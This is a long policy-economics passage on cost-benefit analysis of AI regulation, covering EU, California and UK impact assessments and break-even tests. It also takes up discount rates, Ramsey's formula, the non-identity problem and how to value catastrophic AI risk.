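These numbers are small enough that a realistic benefit could cover the costs, but officials would still have to judge how much harm AI systems do and how much of it the rules would prevent. If a resident would pay €10 a year to be free of all such harm, the rules would have to prevent about 13 percent of it to be worth €1.33.

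Dividing by a whole population also makes almost any cost look trivial. The same €600 million comes to about €10,500 for each of the 57,000 systems in the Commission's highest estimate, a figure that would matter much more to a small vendor. A hundred laws that each cost €1.33 per resident would cost a family of four more than €500 a year.

The €1.33 figure also compares the rules only with doing nothing. Extending the same requirements to all AI systems would have cost roughly €8 to €13 more per resident, and the Commission had to judge whether the additional protection was worth that much. It could have asked the public the same question, stating the cost per resident.

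The break-even test can also include distributional weights. If rich shareholders bore the whole cost and each euro they lost counted a quarter as much as a euro lost by an average resident, the break-even benefit would fall from €1.33 to about €0.33.

### California's assessment

California requires a standardized impact assessment for any state regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The state's privacy agency had to commission one for a package of rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The package required some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits, assess the risks of using personal data, and let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as hiring.

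Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. Like the EU's researchers, they multiplied hours by wages. A risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Complying with the automated-decision rules would take 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law made automated decisions, so they averaged the costs for a quarter, half and all of them to get $835 million.

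The only benefit they priced was a reduction in seven types of cybercrime, such as ransomware and identity theft. For 2027, they started from the losses they expected Californians to report to the FBI:

$2.4 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 ≈ $1.5 billion

The analysts borrowed both percentages from other sources. The FBI had found that about 20 percent of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, reported the crime, and the analysts applied that rate to all seven crimes. The 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey, which found that data breaches cost more at organizations with a high level of noncompliance with cybersecurity rules. Those organizations may be careless in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that an audit would cut losses by 12.6 percent.

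The forecast of future crime matters even more. The analysts expected reported losses in California to reach $105.2 billion in 2036 without the rules, nearly three times what victims reported to the FBI for all cybercrimes from 2019 to 2023. They calculated each crime's growth rate by dividing its total percentage increase by the number of years, then apparently compounded that rate, which overstates growth. If losses rise eightfold in seven years, their method gives a growth rate of 100 percent a year, but the compound rate is only about 35 percent. Over nine more years, compounding at 100 percent multiplies the losses by 512, rather than by about 14 at 35 percent.

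In the assessment, all of these priced benefits go to businesses. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), the agency couldn't find information to reliably quantify the benefits to consumers. Behnke and colleagues expected the automated-decision rules to reduce hiring discrimination, because businesses would check whether their tools were fair, but they had no data to value this benefit.

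Critics mostly disputed the costs and the savings. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments. The American Enterprise Institute article *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) objects to averaging the three scenarios and to assuming that businesses would do all the work themselves. Hiring outside consultants at $148 an hour would raise the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760.

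Those are fair objections, but AEI also uses the official figures to estimate that the automated-decision rules will cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. That can't be right, because the official figures add up to only $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, even before discounting. AEI's estimate also leaves out the benefits.

### What happened when California narrowed the rules

In May 2025 the agency narrowed the automated-decision rules to technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. It dropped decisions about insurance and criminal justice, and deleted a requirement that tools for identifying or profiling people by their physical traits be checked to make sure they worked and didn't discriminate. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the new definition left out tools that assist human decision makers, although research shows that people rely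 on automated systems too much.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives revised estimates:

| | Original package | Revised package |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses under the automated-decision rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Direct costs over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Priced benefits in the first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
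| Priced benefits in the tenth year | $66.3 billion | $111 billion |
| Priced benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Priced benefits of the automated-decision rules | None | None |

A weaker package therefore appears to bring $96 billion more in benefits. The agency attributes the increase to reductions in cybercrime that will keep growing once the audits are fully in place, but a likelier reason is that the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Dropping 2027 and adding 2037 would raise the original total to about $296 billion, and phasing in the audits would account for the difference from the revised total.

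The revised total includes the savings of thousands of businesses that no longer had to offer an opt-out, but it leaves out the loss to the people who could have used it, because the original assessment had put no value on that option.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form that accompanied the final rules, states that the unquantified benefits are much more significant than the unquantified costs. Its comparison of alternatives is less helpful because the agency seems to have compared revised figures for its own rules with old figures for the alternatives. The statement lists the less strict alternative as costing $7.8 billion, more than the adopted rules, and the stricter one as bringing only $186 billion in benefits.

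Officials would have learned more from a break-even test. The remaining automated-decision rules cost about $448 million over ten years, or $1.14 a year for each of California's 39 million residents. But they now help only people who face a decision without human involvement. If there are 1 million such people a year, the protection has to be worth about $45 to each for the rules to break even. The package took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the privacy research group FPF (2025), but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules. The first records of how many people opt out should make the break-even estimate easier.

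### The British evidence

The UK's digital ministry commissioned a broader study before settling its AI policy. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compares two ways of regulating AI with a baseline of no new AI rules. One creates a central AI regulator, and the other adapts the rules of existing regulators in areas such as finance and health.

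Most such analyses cover only compliance costs, according to annexes that the UK government published with the study, and the EU's supporting study calculated nothing else. The consultants on the UK study also modeled the effects of banning some AI systems, of greater consumer trust, and of uncertainty that might deter investors. They included the costs to regulators and to ordinary firms that build AI for internal use. They found that bans would reduce the value of the AI market much more than any other measure. Greater trust could offset a significant part of the costs, but they called this finding indicative because the evidence was so limited.

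Modelling the AI market improves on counting only what firms spend on paperwork, because a rule can also change what people buy. But the market's value isn't the same as the public's welfare. Suppose the government banned a system that manipulated people into buying £50 million of products they didn't want. The model would record a £50 million loss, while the assessment would describe the customers' gain only in words. The model can also overstate a rule's benefits, since people may buy more because they feel safer, even if the products are no safer.

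The consultants wrote that it was not yet possible to quantify the benefits of preventing harm, and they discussed harms such as discrimination and social manipulation separately. They also warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone. The warning was necessary because trust was almost the only benefit of regulation that the model could measure.

### When standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't fit

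Gibson and Tang (2025) argue in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, that AI rules do not fit easily into standard cost-benefit analysis. The costs and benefits are very uncertain, and some possible harms are close to existential. Standard analysis requires a probability and a value for each outcome, and analysts have neither for many AI risks.

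They recommend several alternatives, starting with break-even analysis. They also borrow the idea of a standard measure of risk from environmental regulation, where agencies often compare chemicals by the number of extra cancer cases expected per million people exposed. An AI equivalent might be the number of seriously wrong decisions per million people assessed, which would let officials compare a hiring tool with a credit-scoring tool without pricing either kind of mistake. Finally, they want better qualitative reasoning. For the audits, officials could state how many people the errors affect, how serious and reversible the damage is, and how strong the evidence is, instead of writing that protection would improve.

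Their most useful suggestion is to treat a regulation as a real option, an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. Suppose the audits are equally likely to be worth $10 or $40 to each applicant. The average is $25, so a permanent rule would bring $100 million in benefits for $120 million in costs, an expected loss of $20 million a year. If the agency instead required the audits for one year, measured the benefit and kept them only if it was $40, the expected result would be:

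First year: $100 million − $120 million = −$20 million

Each later year: 0.5 × ($160 million − $120 million) = +$20 million

The trial recovers its expected loss in the second year and gains $20 million in every year after that, ignoring discounting and the cost of the study.

A trial rule works only if the agency measures the benefit and is willing to end the rule. Vendors can't get back what they spent setting up the audits, and by the end of the trial the audit firms would be lobbying to keep the audits. The same reasoning can also favor waiting before regulating, if the harm in the meantime is small and reversible. A worker can usually find another job, although some careers never recover. Waiting is much riskier if the harm might be permanent.

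Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, which favors action against serious harm before the evidence is complete. Their argument is persuasive for near-existential risks, although officials can't work out from the principle how much to spend. The argument is much weaker for job-screening tools, where cautious rules can also harm people by keeping a fairer tool off the market.

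### Whether rights should have a price

Some critics object to putting a price on harms that violate a right. Steven Kelman argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that a decision can be right even if its benefits don't exceed its costs, and that putting a price on something can reduce its value. Asking a woman what she would pay to avoid losing a job because of her sex treats fair treatment as something she has to buy. Asking how much she would accept to give it up might make more sense, but she might reasonably refuse any amount.

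When surveys ask what people would pay for protection from a harm, some answer zero because they object to paying for something they are owed as a right. Analysts usually discard these "protest" answers, which removes some of the people who take the right most seriously.

Putting a price on a harm can also justify causing it. If an agency valued a wrongful rejection at $20,000 and a vendor saved $25,000 for each one by skipping its checks, an ordinary total of costs and benefits would favor skipping them. In its 2021 assessment, the European Commission rejected this kind of trade-off for recruitment software.

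The main argument for pricing these harms is that a harm without a price tends to count as zero. This happened when Californians lost the right to opt out, and when the European Commission priced the savings from delaying the AI Act but not the protection Europeans lost. It doesn't always happen, since the EU adopted the AI Act without a single figure for its benefits.

The objection seems right about whether an employer may discriminate, which a survey shouldn't decide. It is less convincing about how much to spend on preventing discrimination, because no government spends without limit on protecting rights. For example, governments decide how many judges to hire even though everyone has a right to a fair trial.

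For that kind of decision, break-even analysis has the advantage that nobody has to state what a violation is worth to the victim. The audits cost $120 million a year and prevent 4,000 wrongful job losses, or $30,000 for each one. An official can decide whether that is too much to ask of the vendors' owners. If the owners bear the whole cost, the 2023 weights lower the break-even value to about $4,300 for each job loss prevented.

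## Future people and the discount rate

Some AI rules would cost money now and prevent harm decades later, partly to people not yet born. To add up effects that arrive at different times, analysts reduce later ones by a percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. The choice of rate makes little difference over a few years, but over a century it can change the total more than distributional weights do.

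### The arithmetic

If savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation, $100 today becomes $103 next year. An analyst who uses a 3 percent rate therefore counts $103 next year as $100 today. For an effect t years away and a discount rate of r:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)^t

A $1 billion harm 100 years from now has a present value of about $1.2 million at a discount rate of 7 percent, $52 million at 3 percent and $138 million at 2 percent. At 7 percent, a rule that cost $2 million today and was certain to prevent the whole harm would fail a cost-benefit test. The usual justification for discounting is that $1.2 million invested at 7 percent would grow to about $1 billion in 100 years.

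The choice of discount rate has a large effect over 40 years. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer decades after infection. A benefit of $4,500 in 40 years is worth about $300 today at a 7 percent discount rate and about $2,000 at 2 percent.

Suppose a rule required vendors of job-screening tools to spend $120 million now to store their tools' training data, and regulators used the records 20 years later to spare applicants $200 million of harm. That benefit would be worth about $135 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $111 million at 3 percent and $52 million at 7 percent, so it would exceed the cost only at 2 percent. If regulators used the records after three years, the benefit would exceed the cost at all three rates.

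### Official rates

| Guidance | Discount rate | Present value of a $1 billion harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US circular of 2003, in force again | 3 percent and 7 percent | $52 million and $1.2 million |
| US circular of 2023, revoked | 2.0 percent, falling in steps to 1.1 percent for 2164–2172 | $152 million |
| European Commission toolbox | 3 percent | $52 million |
| UK Green Book, 2022 edition | 3.5 percent for 30 years, then 3 percent to year 75 and 2.5 percent to year 125, and eventually 1 percent | $51 million |

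In 2003, the US OMB based its 3 percent discount rate on the average after-inflation return on 10-year government bonds, which shows how people trade spending now for spending later. It used a 7 percent rate, the average pre-tax return on private capital, for rules whose costs displace private investment.

Both figures look dated. According to OMB's *Draft Circular A-4 Preamble*, the 2003 method would have given only 1.4 percent for 1993–2022, or 1.7 percent if bonds were used to measure expected inflation directly. Febrizio and colleagues report that OMB raised the final figure to 2.0 percent by switching to another price index. Resources for the Future, a research institution, reached 2.0 percent by a different route. In *RFF Comments on the Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4*, Morgenstern, Newell and colleagues (2023) argued that 1.7 percent was too sensitive to the years chosen, and that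 30-year bonds pay about 0.6 percentage points more than 10-year ones.

There is still a case for 3 percent because real yields averaged about that much from 1985 to 2014 and central banks held interest rates down for years after the financial crisis. But OMB noted that the decline in yields began about 20 years before the crisis. OMB (2026) forecasts real yields of 1.6 percent on 10-year bonds and 2.0 percent on 30-year bonds. Agencies may use those forecasts for some federal spending decisions but not for regulatory analysis, which relies on an older OMB estimate.

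The 7 percent rate is harder to defend over long periods. It includes investors' reward for taking risks and profits from market power, neither of which has much bearing on how to value a future harm. In 2023, OMB replaced it with a direct adjustment that counts each dollar of displaced investment as somewhat more than a dollar, up to $1.20 in the draft. If the audits displaced only investment, their $120 million cost would count as at most $144 million. Using 7 percent instead of 2 percent would cut the value of a benefit 100 years away by a factor of about 120.

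Agencies have begun to drop the 2 percent figure. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency changed the rate in software that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air and removed a link to the 2023 guidance.

The falling British and 2023 American rates come from uncertainty about interest rates, not from a decision to give future people more weight. Suppose the right rate for the future is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. A dollar in 100 years is then worth either 37 cents or 5 cents today. The average is 21 cents, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.6 percent. Over 200 years, the equivalent rate is about 1.3 percent, because the high-rate case contributes less and less to the average. OMB (2023) produced its schedule by simulating 100,000 possible paths of the interest rate.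 Compared with a constant 2 percent, the schedule raises the present value of the $1 billion harm only from $138 million to $152 million over 100 years, but from about $52 million to $80 million over 149 years.

### Ramsey's formula

Economists can also build a discount rate from its causes. The British mathematician Frank Ramsey supplied the method in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save:

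r = d + ε × g

Here d is pure time preference, the rate at which society cares less about well-being just because it comes later. The symbol ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The second term reflects the assumption that future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will add less to their well-being.

A discount rate can be a distributional weight applied between generations, since both can reflect the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Both use the same ε, which is 1.4 in the 2023 circular. Suppose consumption per person grows by 1.4 percent a year. After a century people are about four times as rich as we are, so their weight is 4^(−1.4), or about 0.14. Ramsey's formula with no pure time preference gives a discount rate of 1.4 × 1.4 percent, or about 2 percent, and discounting at that rate for a century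 also multiplies a dollar by about 0.14.

The weight changes a great deal with how rich the future turns out to be:

| Consumption per person in 100 years | Yearly growth | Weight at ε = 1.4 | What a $1 billion harm counts as today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | −0.7 percent | 2.64 | $2.6 billion |
| The same | 0 | 1.00 | $1 billion |
| Four times today's | 1.4 percent | 0.14 | $144 million |
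| Nineteen times today's | 3 percent | 0.016 | $16 million |

If AI makes future people much richer, income weights reduce the value of protecting them, and a higher elasticity reduces it further. If AI leaves them poorer, both effects reverse. Anyone who supports steep weights to help today's poor must also accept a small weight for rich descendants.

Critics of distributional weighting often accept a positive discount rate on the ground that future people will be better off. But if a dollar counts for less because its recipient lives in a richer century, it is hard to see why it should count in full when its recipient lives in a richer household. Critics can avoid this objection by treating the discount rate purely as the return on investments, with no judgment about anyone's well-being, but then they can't use the growing wealth of future people to justify the rate.

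Official practice is also inconsistent. The British Treasury's 2022 manual uses an elasticity of 1.3 for weights between rich and poor but 1 for discounting. Its discount rate is 1.5 percent plus 1 × 2 percent growth, or 3.5 percent; an elasticity of 1.3 would make it 4.1 percent. The draft American circular let agencies use Ramsey's formula, but as Febrizio and colleagues point out, OMB deleted that option from the final version and kept 1.4 for weights. At 2 percent growth, an elasticity of 1.4 implies a discount rate of 2.8 percent before adding anything for impatience, more than the 2.0 percent that OMB took from bond markets. Reconciling the two would require a negative pure time preference, which OMB acknowledged in the preamble isn't plausible. Either 1.4 is too high or bond yields depend on factors outside Ramsey's formula, and probably both are true to some extent.

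Analysts who use both distributional weights and a discount rate can also count growth twice. If an analyst gives people in 2126 a weight of 0.14 because they are four times richer than today's median household, and then discounts at 2 percent, the $1 billion harm falls to about $20 million. Analysts can avoid this by measuring each group's income against the median of its own time, so that only the discount rate accounts for growth.

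Average growth also doesn't show who gains. If AI quadrupled average incomes but left many job applicants on $50,000, a wrongful rejection would hurt them as much as it hurts applicants on that income now. Their losses should therefore get a weight of 1.76, which is what the formula gives for $50,000 relative to today's median income. An analyst who used the average would give them about a twelfth of that.

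The dollar value assigned to harms without a market price should grow over time. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, the value of preventing a death would increase from $12 million to $48 million when people are four times richer. Preventing one death a century from now would then be worth about $6.6 million today at a 2 percent discount rate, $2.5 million at 3 percent and $55,000 at 7 percent. Leaving out this growth would cut each figure by three quarters.

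### When the rule itself affects growth

For most regulations, an analyst can take growth as given. An AI rule, however, could slow growth or prevent a disaster that would leave people poorer. In that case, uncertainty about growth matters more than the average forecast.

Suppose people a century from now are equally likely to be four times as rich as people today or half as rich. Their average income would be 2.25 times today's, which has a weight of about 0.32, so a $1 billion harm to them would count as $320 million. Averaging the weights for the two possible incomes instead gives 1.39, and the harm counts as $1.4 billion, more than four times as much. If people were certain to be four times as rich, the harm would count as $144 million, but a 5 percent chance of the poorer future raises that to about $270 million.

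Morgenstern and colleagues recommend Ramsey's formula for such cases. They report that in climate policy, ignoring the link between growth and damage can change estimated benefits by a factor of two or more. They consider the formula unnecessary for near-term effects, where growth is fairly predictable. A hiring rule clearly fits that description. A rule on the most capable AI models may not, although nobody has good probability estimates for the calculation.

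The formula can also count against a cautious rule. If slower AI development left people permanently poorer, the loss would recur every year, and a low discount rate gives permanent losses a high present value. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth about $14 billion today at 7 percent, $33 billion at 3 percent and $50 billion at 2 percent. Economist Tyler Cowen favors a zero rate to protect future generations and concludes from it that governments should pursue rapid growth, according to a paper from the Mercatus Center. Anyone who uses a low rate to justify AI rules needs a separate argument that the rules don't slow growth much.

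### Whether later well-being counts for less

The term d in Ramsey's formula discounts future welfare because it comes later, regardless of how rich people are. If d is 1 percent a year, a person's suffering a century from now counts a little over a third as much as the same suffering today. Ramsey included the term in his formula but called this practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

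Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argued that discounting uses time as a proxy for other things that do matter. Later effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and money can earn a return in the meantime, but an analyst can account for each of these directly. A nuclear accident that is sure to happen is no less bad for happening later, just as it is no less bad for happening farther away. In *Reasons and Persons* he noted that at a 5 percent discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

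John Broome distinguishes discounting goods from discounting well-being. A sack of rice next year is worth less than a sack now, because someone with rice now can plant it and have more next year. This justifies discounting rice and most other things priced in a cost-benefit analysis, but not the well-being of the people who eat the rice.

The main argument on the other side is that savers accept a lower reward when it comes sooner, and governments that ignore this replace citizens' preferences with their own. But those savers are all alive now. Broughel (2023), in a comment on the draft circular, called it arbitrary to leave out young children and future generations, whose preferences don't show up in market interest rates. Another paper from the Mercatus Center states, "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." A person's impatience may be a good reason to discount their own later benefits,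 but it is a poor reason to discount somebody else's.

The best-known dispute over these numbers was about climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1 percent for pure time preference, and only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. The economist William Nordhaus objected and used rates in line with market returns:

Stern: 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent

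Nordhaus: 1.5 + 2 × 2.0 = 5.5 percent

A $1 billion harm in 100 years is worth about $249 million today at Stern's discount rate and $4.7 million at Nordhaus's, a ratio of more than 50. Pure time preference accounts for only about a factor of four. The rest comes from elasticity and growth, so someone could reject pure time preference, keep Nordhaus's other assumptions, and still get a value much closer to his than to Stern's. Nordhaus's elasticity of 2 would also give the owners of the job-screening vendors a weight of 0.14 and the applicants 2.25, which would make the audits' weighted net benefit about $163 million.

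Nordhaus also showed that a near-zero rate can justify large sacrifices by people alive now. Suppose climate damage will cost 0.1 percent of consumption each year, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. He calculated that, at Stern's values, it would be worth giving up more than half of one year's world consumption today to prevent it. Parfit's answer to this serious objection was that if there is a limit to the sacrifices a generation has to make, officials should state that limit openly rather than discount, because discounting also reduces the weight given to harms that would cost very little to prevent.

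Viscusi, who also objects to income weights (see above), opposes special treatment for later generations. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* he complains that supporters of a lower rate ask only how much lower it should be, and he wants one consistent rate for all effects. Consistency prevents one kind of manipulation, in which an agency picks a low rate for benefits and a high one for costs, but it doesn't show which rate to use.

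Investment is a better reason for discounting than impatience, but like the potential compensation test, it requires only that the victims could be compensated. On this reasoning, the $1.2 million is enough because it could grow to $1 billion and pay them, even if no one sets it aside. No government has a fund for people harmed by AI in 2126. If the money instead goes to today's shareholders, who spend it, the future victims are harmed and receive no compensation.

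Economists' opinions reflect the ethical disagreement. In a survey that OMB cites in the preamble, at least one expert would accept a rate as low as −3 percent for long-lived projects, but supporters of a zero or negative rate are a minority.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Even with the right discount rate, it is hard to say whom a rule benefits in the distant future. A distributional analysis compares how the same people fare with and without a rule, but over a century the rule may change which people are born.

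If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. Hiring rules change where people work, whom they meet and when they start a family, and these differences multiply with each generation. By 2126, almost everyone alive could be someone who would not have been born under a different policy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Suppose weak AI rules save companies money today but leave public records so unreliable that everyone alive in 2126 loses $1,000 a year. Stricter rules would not have left a person living then $1,000 better off, because that person would not exist under them. If their life is worth living, the weak rules haven't made them worse off.

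A person who exists only because weak AI rules were adopted would pay nothing to have had stricter ones, and might pay a lot to keep the weak ones. Companies gain and no identifiable person loses, so the weak rules pass a cost-benefit test based on willingness to pay, however large the damage is. Parfit considered a policy of building a nuclear waste site that is safe for centuries, until an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people who owe their existence to the policy. He thought the policy was clearly wrong, and almost everyone agrees with him.

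Derek Parfit's solution to the non-identity problem was to compare outcomes instead of persons. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. An analyst can therefore treat "whoever is alive in 2126" as a group. A social welfare function already does this, since it adds up the well-being at each income level without identifying individuals. The non-identity problem is therefore more serious for the unweighted sum, which relies on the idea that winners could compensate losers, than for the weighted one.

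The non-identity problem is also a problem for views that compare individual claims. On Voorhoeve's account, people who would not exist under a stricter rule have no claim to it, because they would gain nothing from it. A defender of these views can ask what anyone in a future person's position could object to, whoever that person turns out to be. This seems a natural repair, but it moves these views closer to adding up outcomes, the approach they were meant to replace.

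The repair no longer works when the number of people differs. A population of 100 million people with incomes of $200,000 has higher average well-being than one of 120 million with incomes of $150,000, but which has more in total depends on the income at which well-being is zero. With an elasticity of 1, the second population has about 8 percent more if that income is $10,000, and the first has about 5 percent more if it is $50,000. Adding up well-being also implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happy one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For an ordinary AI rule, nobody can predict even the direction of its effect on population, so an analyst can reasonably assume that the number of people stays the same.

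The problem also does not affect every later harm. Almost everyone who will apply for a job in the next 15 years is already alive, and a baby born this year may live into the 2100s. An assessment could describe future harms separately for people alive now and people not yet born.

### Proposals from the Institute for Law & AI

In its comment on the draft circular, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, asked OMB to make distributional analysis the default for every review and, where possible, to include future generations among the groups (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*). It reasoned that future people have no formal representation and will bear a rule's costs for longer than anyone else. Agencies could treat future generations as one broad group or divide them by period.

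A distributional table for an AI rule could have one row for people alive now and another for people born later, with one column showing harms in the dollars of the year they occur and another showing their present value. The two columns could differ enormously, which is useful for an official to know. The non-identity problem is no objection as long as the row for people born later describes positions rather than particular people.

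The larger difficulty is weighting. Winter and colleagues ask for a distributional analysis but not for weights. If an agency applied the 2023 weights, measured incomes against today's median, and expected a century of ordinary growth, it would give the future group a weight of 0.14. Adding future people to the table could then make the rule look less valuable. Anyone who wants future people's interests to count for more has to argue for that priority directly, because weights based on income won't provide it.

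The second main proposal was a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. They argue that a resource is normally worth more now because its owner can invest it and have more later, but that this reason disappears if the resource is gone for good, as with an extinct species or a used-up mineral. They suggest that releasing the weights of a very powerful AI model may also be irreversible, because nobody can recall copies from the internet.

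The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell object that a zero discount rate can postpone protection. Suppose $120 million spent on audits prevents 4,000 wrongful job losses, and an analyst values preventing a job loss equally in every year. If the money earns 3 percent, it doubles in 24 years and could then prevent 8,000 losses. After another 24 years it could prevent 16,000. Waiting always looks better, so the audits never begin. Limiting the zero rate to irreversible harms mostly answers this objection, since a government that waits while a species dies out can't bring it back later.

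A more damaging objection to a zero rate is that any permanent loss adds up to infinity, so a loss of $1 a year forever outweighs any finite cost. If a rule prevents one permanent loss and causes another, the analyst has to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. A zero rate is also hard to apply when the harm is temporary. Releasing an AI model may be irreversible without causing permanent harm, because the model goes out of date and defenders adapt to it. The analyst would still have to forecast how long the harm lasts, and the result would depend mostly on that forecast.

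As people get richer, things they can't replace become more valuable compared with things they can buy. An analyst can include this effect without changing the discount rate. If a permanent loss causes $1 million of harm in its first year and the annual harm grows by 1.4 percent a year with income, its total present value at a 2 percent discount rate is about $167 million, compared with $50 million if the annual harm stayed the same. Both totals are large but finite, so officials can compare them with the cost of prevention.

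Winter and colleagues offered a weaker alternative, lowering the rate in proportion to how far into the future a rule's effects reach. They supported a falling schedule and noted that Britain and France already had one. They also asked OMB to set a minimum period for every analysis, because people tend to think that bad events are less likely the further away they are. A fixed minimum would add little work if officials could describe the later years in a few sentences when they had no numbers, but it would be pointless if they made numbers up.

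OMB adopted a schedule of declining discount rates in November 2023, but it was withdrawn with the rest of the revision. The 2003 text recognizes that present preferences may be a poor guide to what later generations are owed, and it lets agencies also test a lower, positive rate when a rule has important effects on those generations. At 1 percent, the $1 billion harm a century away would be worth about $370 million today, seven times the figure at 3 percent. An agency writing an AI rule could publish that number now, beside the two it has to report.

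## Catastrophic risk from AI in a cost-benefit sum

Discounting matters much less when a disaster could kill people who are alive now. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause one, for example by helping somebody design a deadly virus or by escaping human control. An agency could value a rule that reduces this risk the same way it values a rule on car brakes.

### Pricing a small cut in the risk

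Suppose an AI disaster would kill everyone in the United States, and a rule lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000:

330,000,000 × 0.0001 = 33,000 expected deaths prevented

33,000 × $12 million = $396 billion

The figure of 33,000 lives saved is an average. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the rule changes nothing, and in the remaining case it saves 330 million people. The total benefit comes to $1,200 per resident and excludes people who live abroad or are born later. If the disaster would otherwise happen in ten years, discounting reduces the total to $325 billion at 2 percent or $201 billion at 7 percent. The 2023 distributional weights would not change the total, because OMB exempted deaths valued at a uniform figure from weighting.

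By the same arithmetic, a rule that costs $120 million a year, like the job-screening audits, would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 33 million each year. Nobody can estimate an effect that small, so almost any cheap rule passes if its supporters think it might help.

### The case for spending on today's people

Many people who want governments to do more to prevent catastrophes appeal to longtermism, which emphasizes the interests of the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the interests of people alive today are reason enough. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 17 percent over a century and 1.85 percent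 over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. To be cautious, they value each death prevented at only $7 million, use a 7 percent discount rate and count all the benefits at the end of the decade:

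330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 expected deaths prevented

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if the analysis includes only them. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per death averted and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

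The weak point is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The argument for it is that, across many worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That restates the estimate without adding evidence. On the cautious assumptions, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true cut were below about 0.06 points.

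Up to $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemized spending is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. The AI part needs to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to break even, which seems a low bar for $10 billion of competent research. But this spending costs only money, while a rule that slows AI development also deprives people of whatever the technology would have given them.

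### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models the best amount to spend on reducing that risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight.

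In the March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly varied assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

The baseline level of spending would cost more than its benefit is worth. At the draft's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, ten years of spending would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure spending in units of ten years' income and the value of life in units of one year's income, which would overstate the value of life tenfold.

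With both in years and everything else unchanged, the first dollar spent on safety returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the ten-year risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk, and the draft's original 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the questions weren't limited to the next decade. Very large spending can therefore be justified only for someone who believes that the risk is high or that safety work is very effective.

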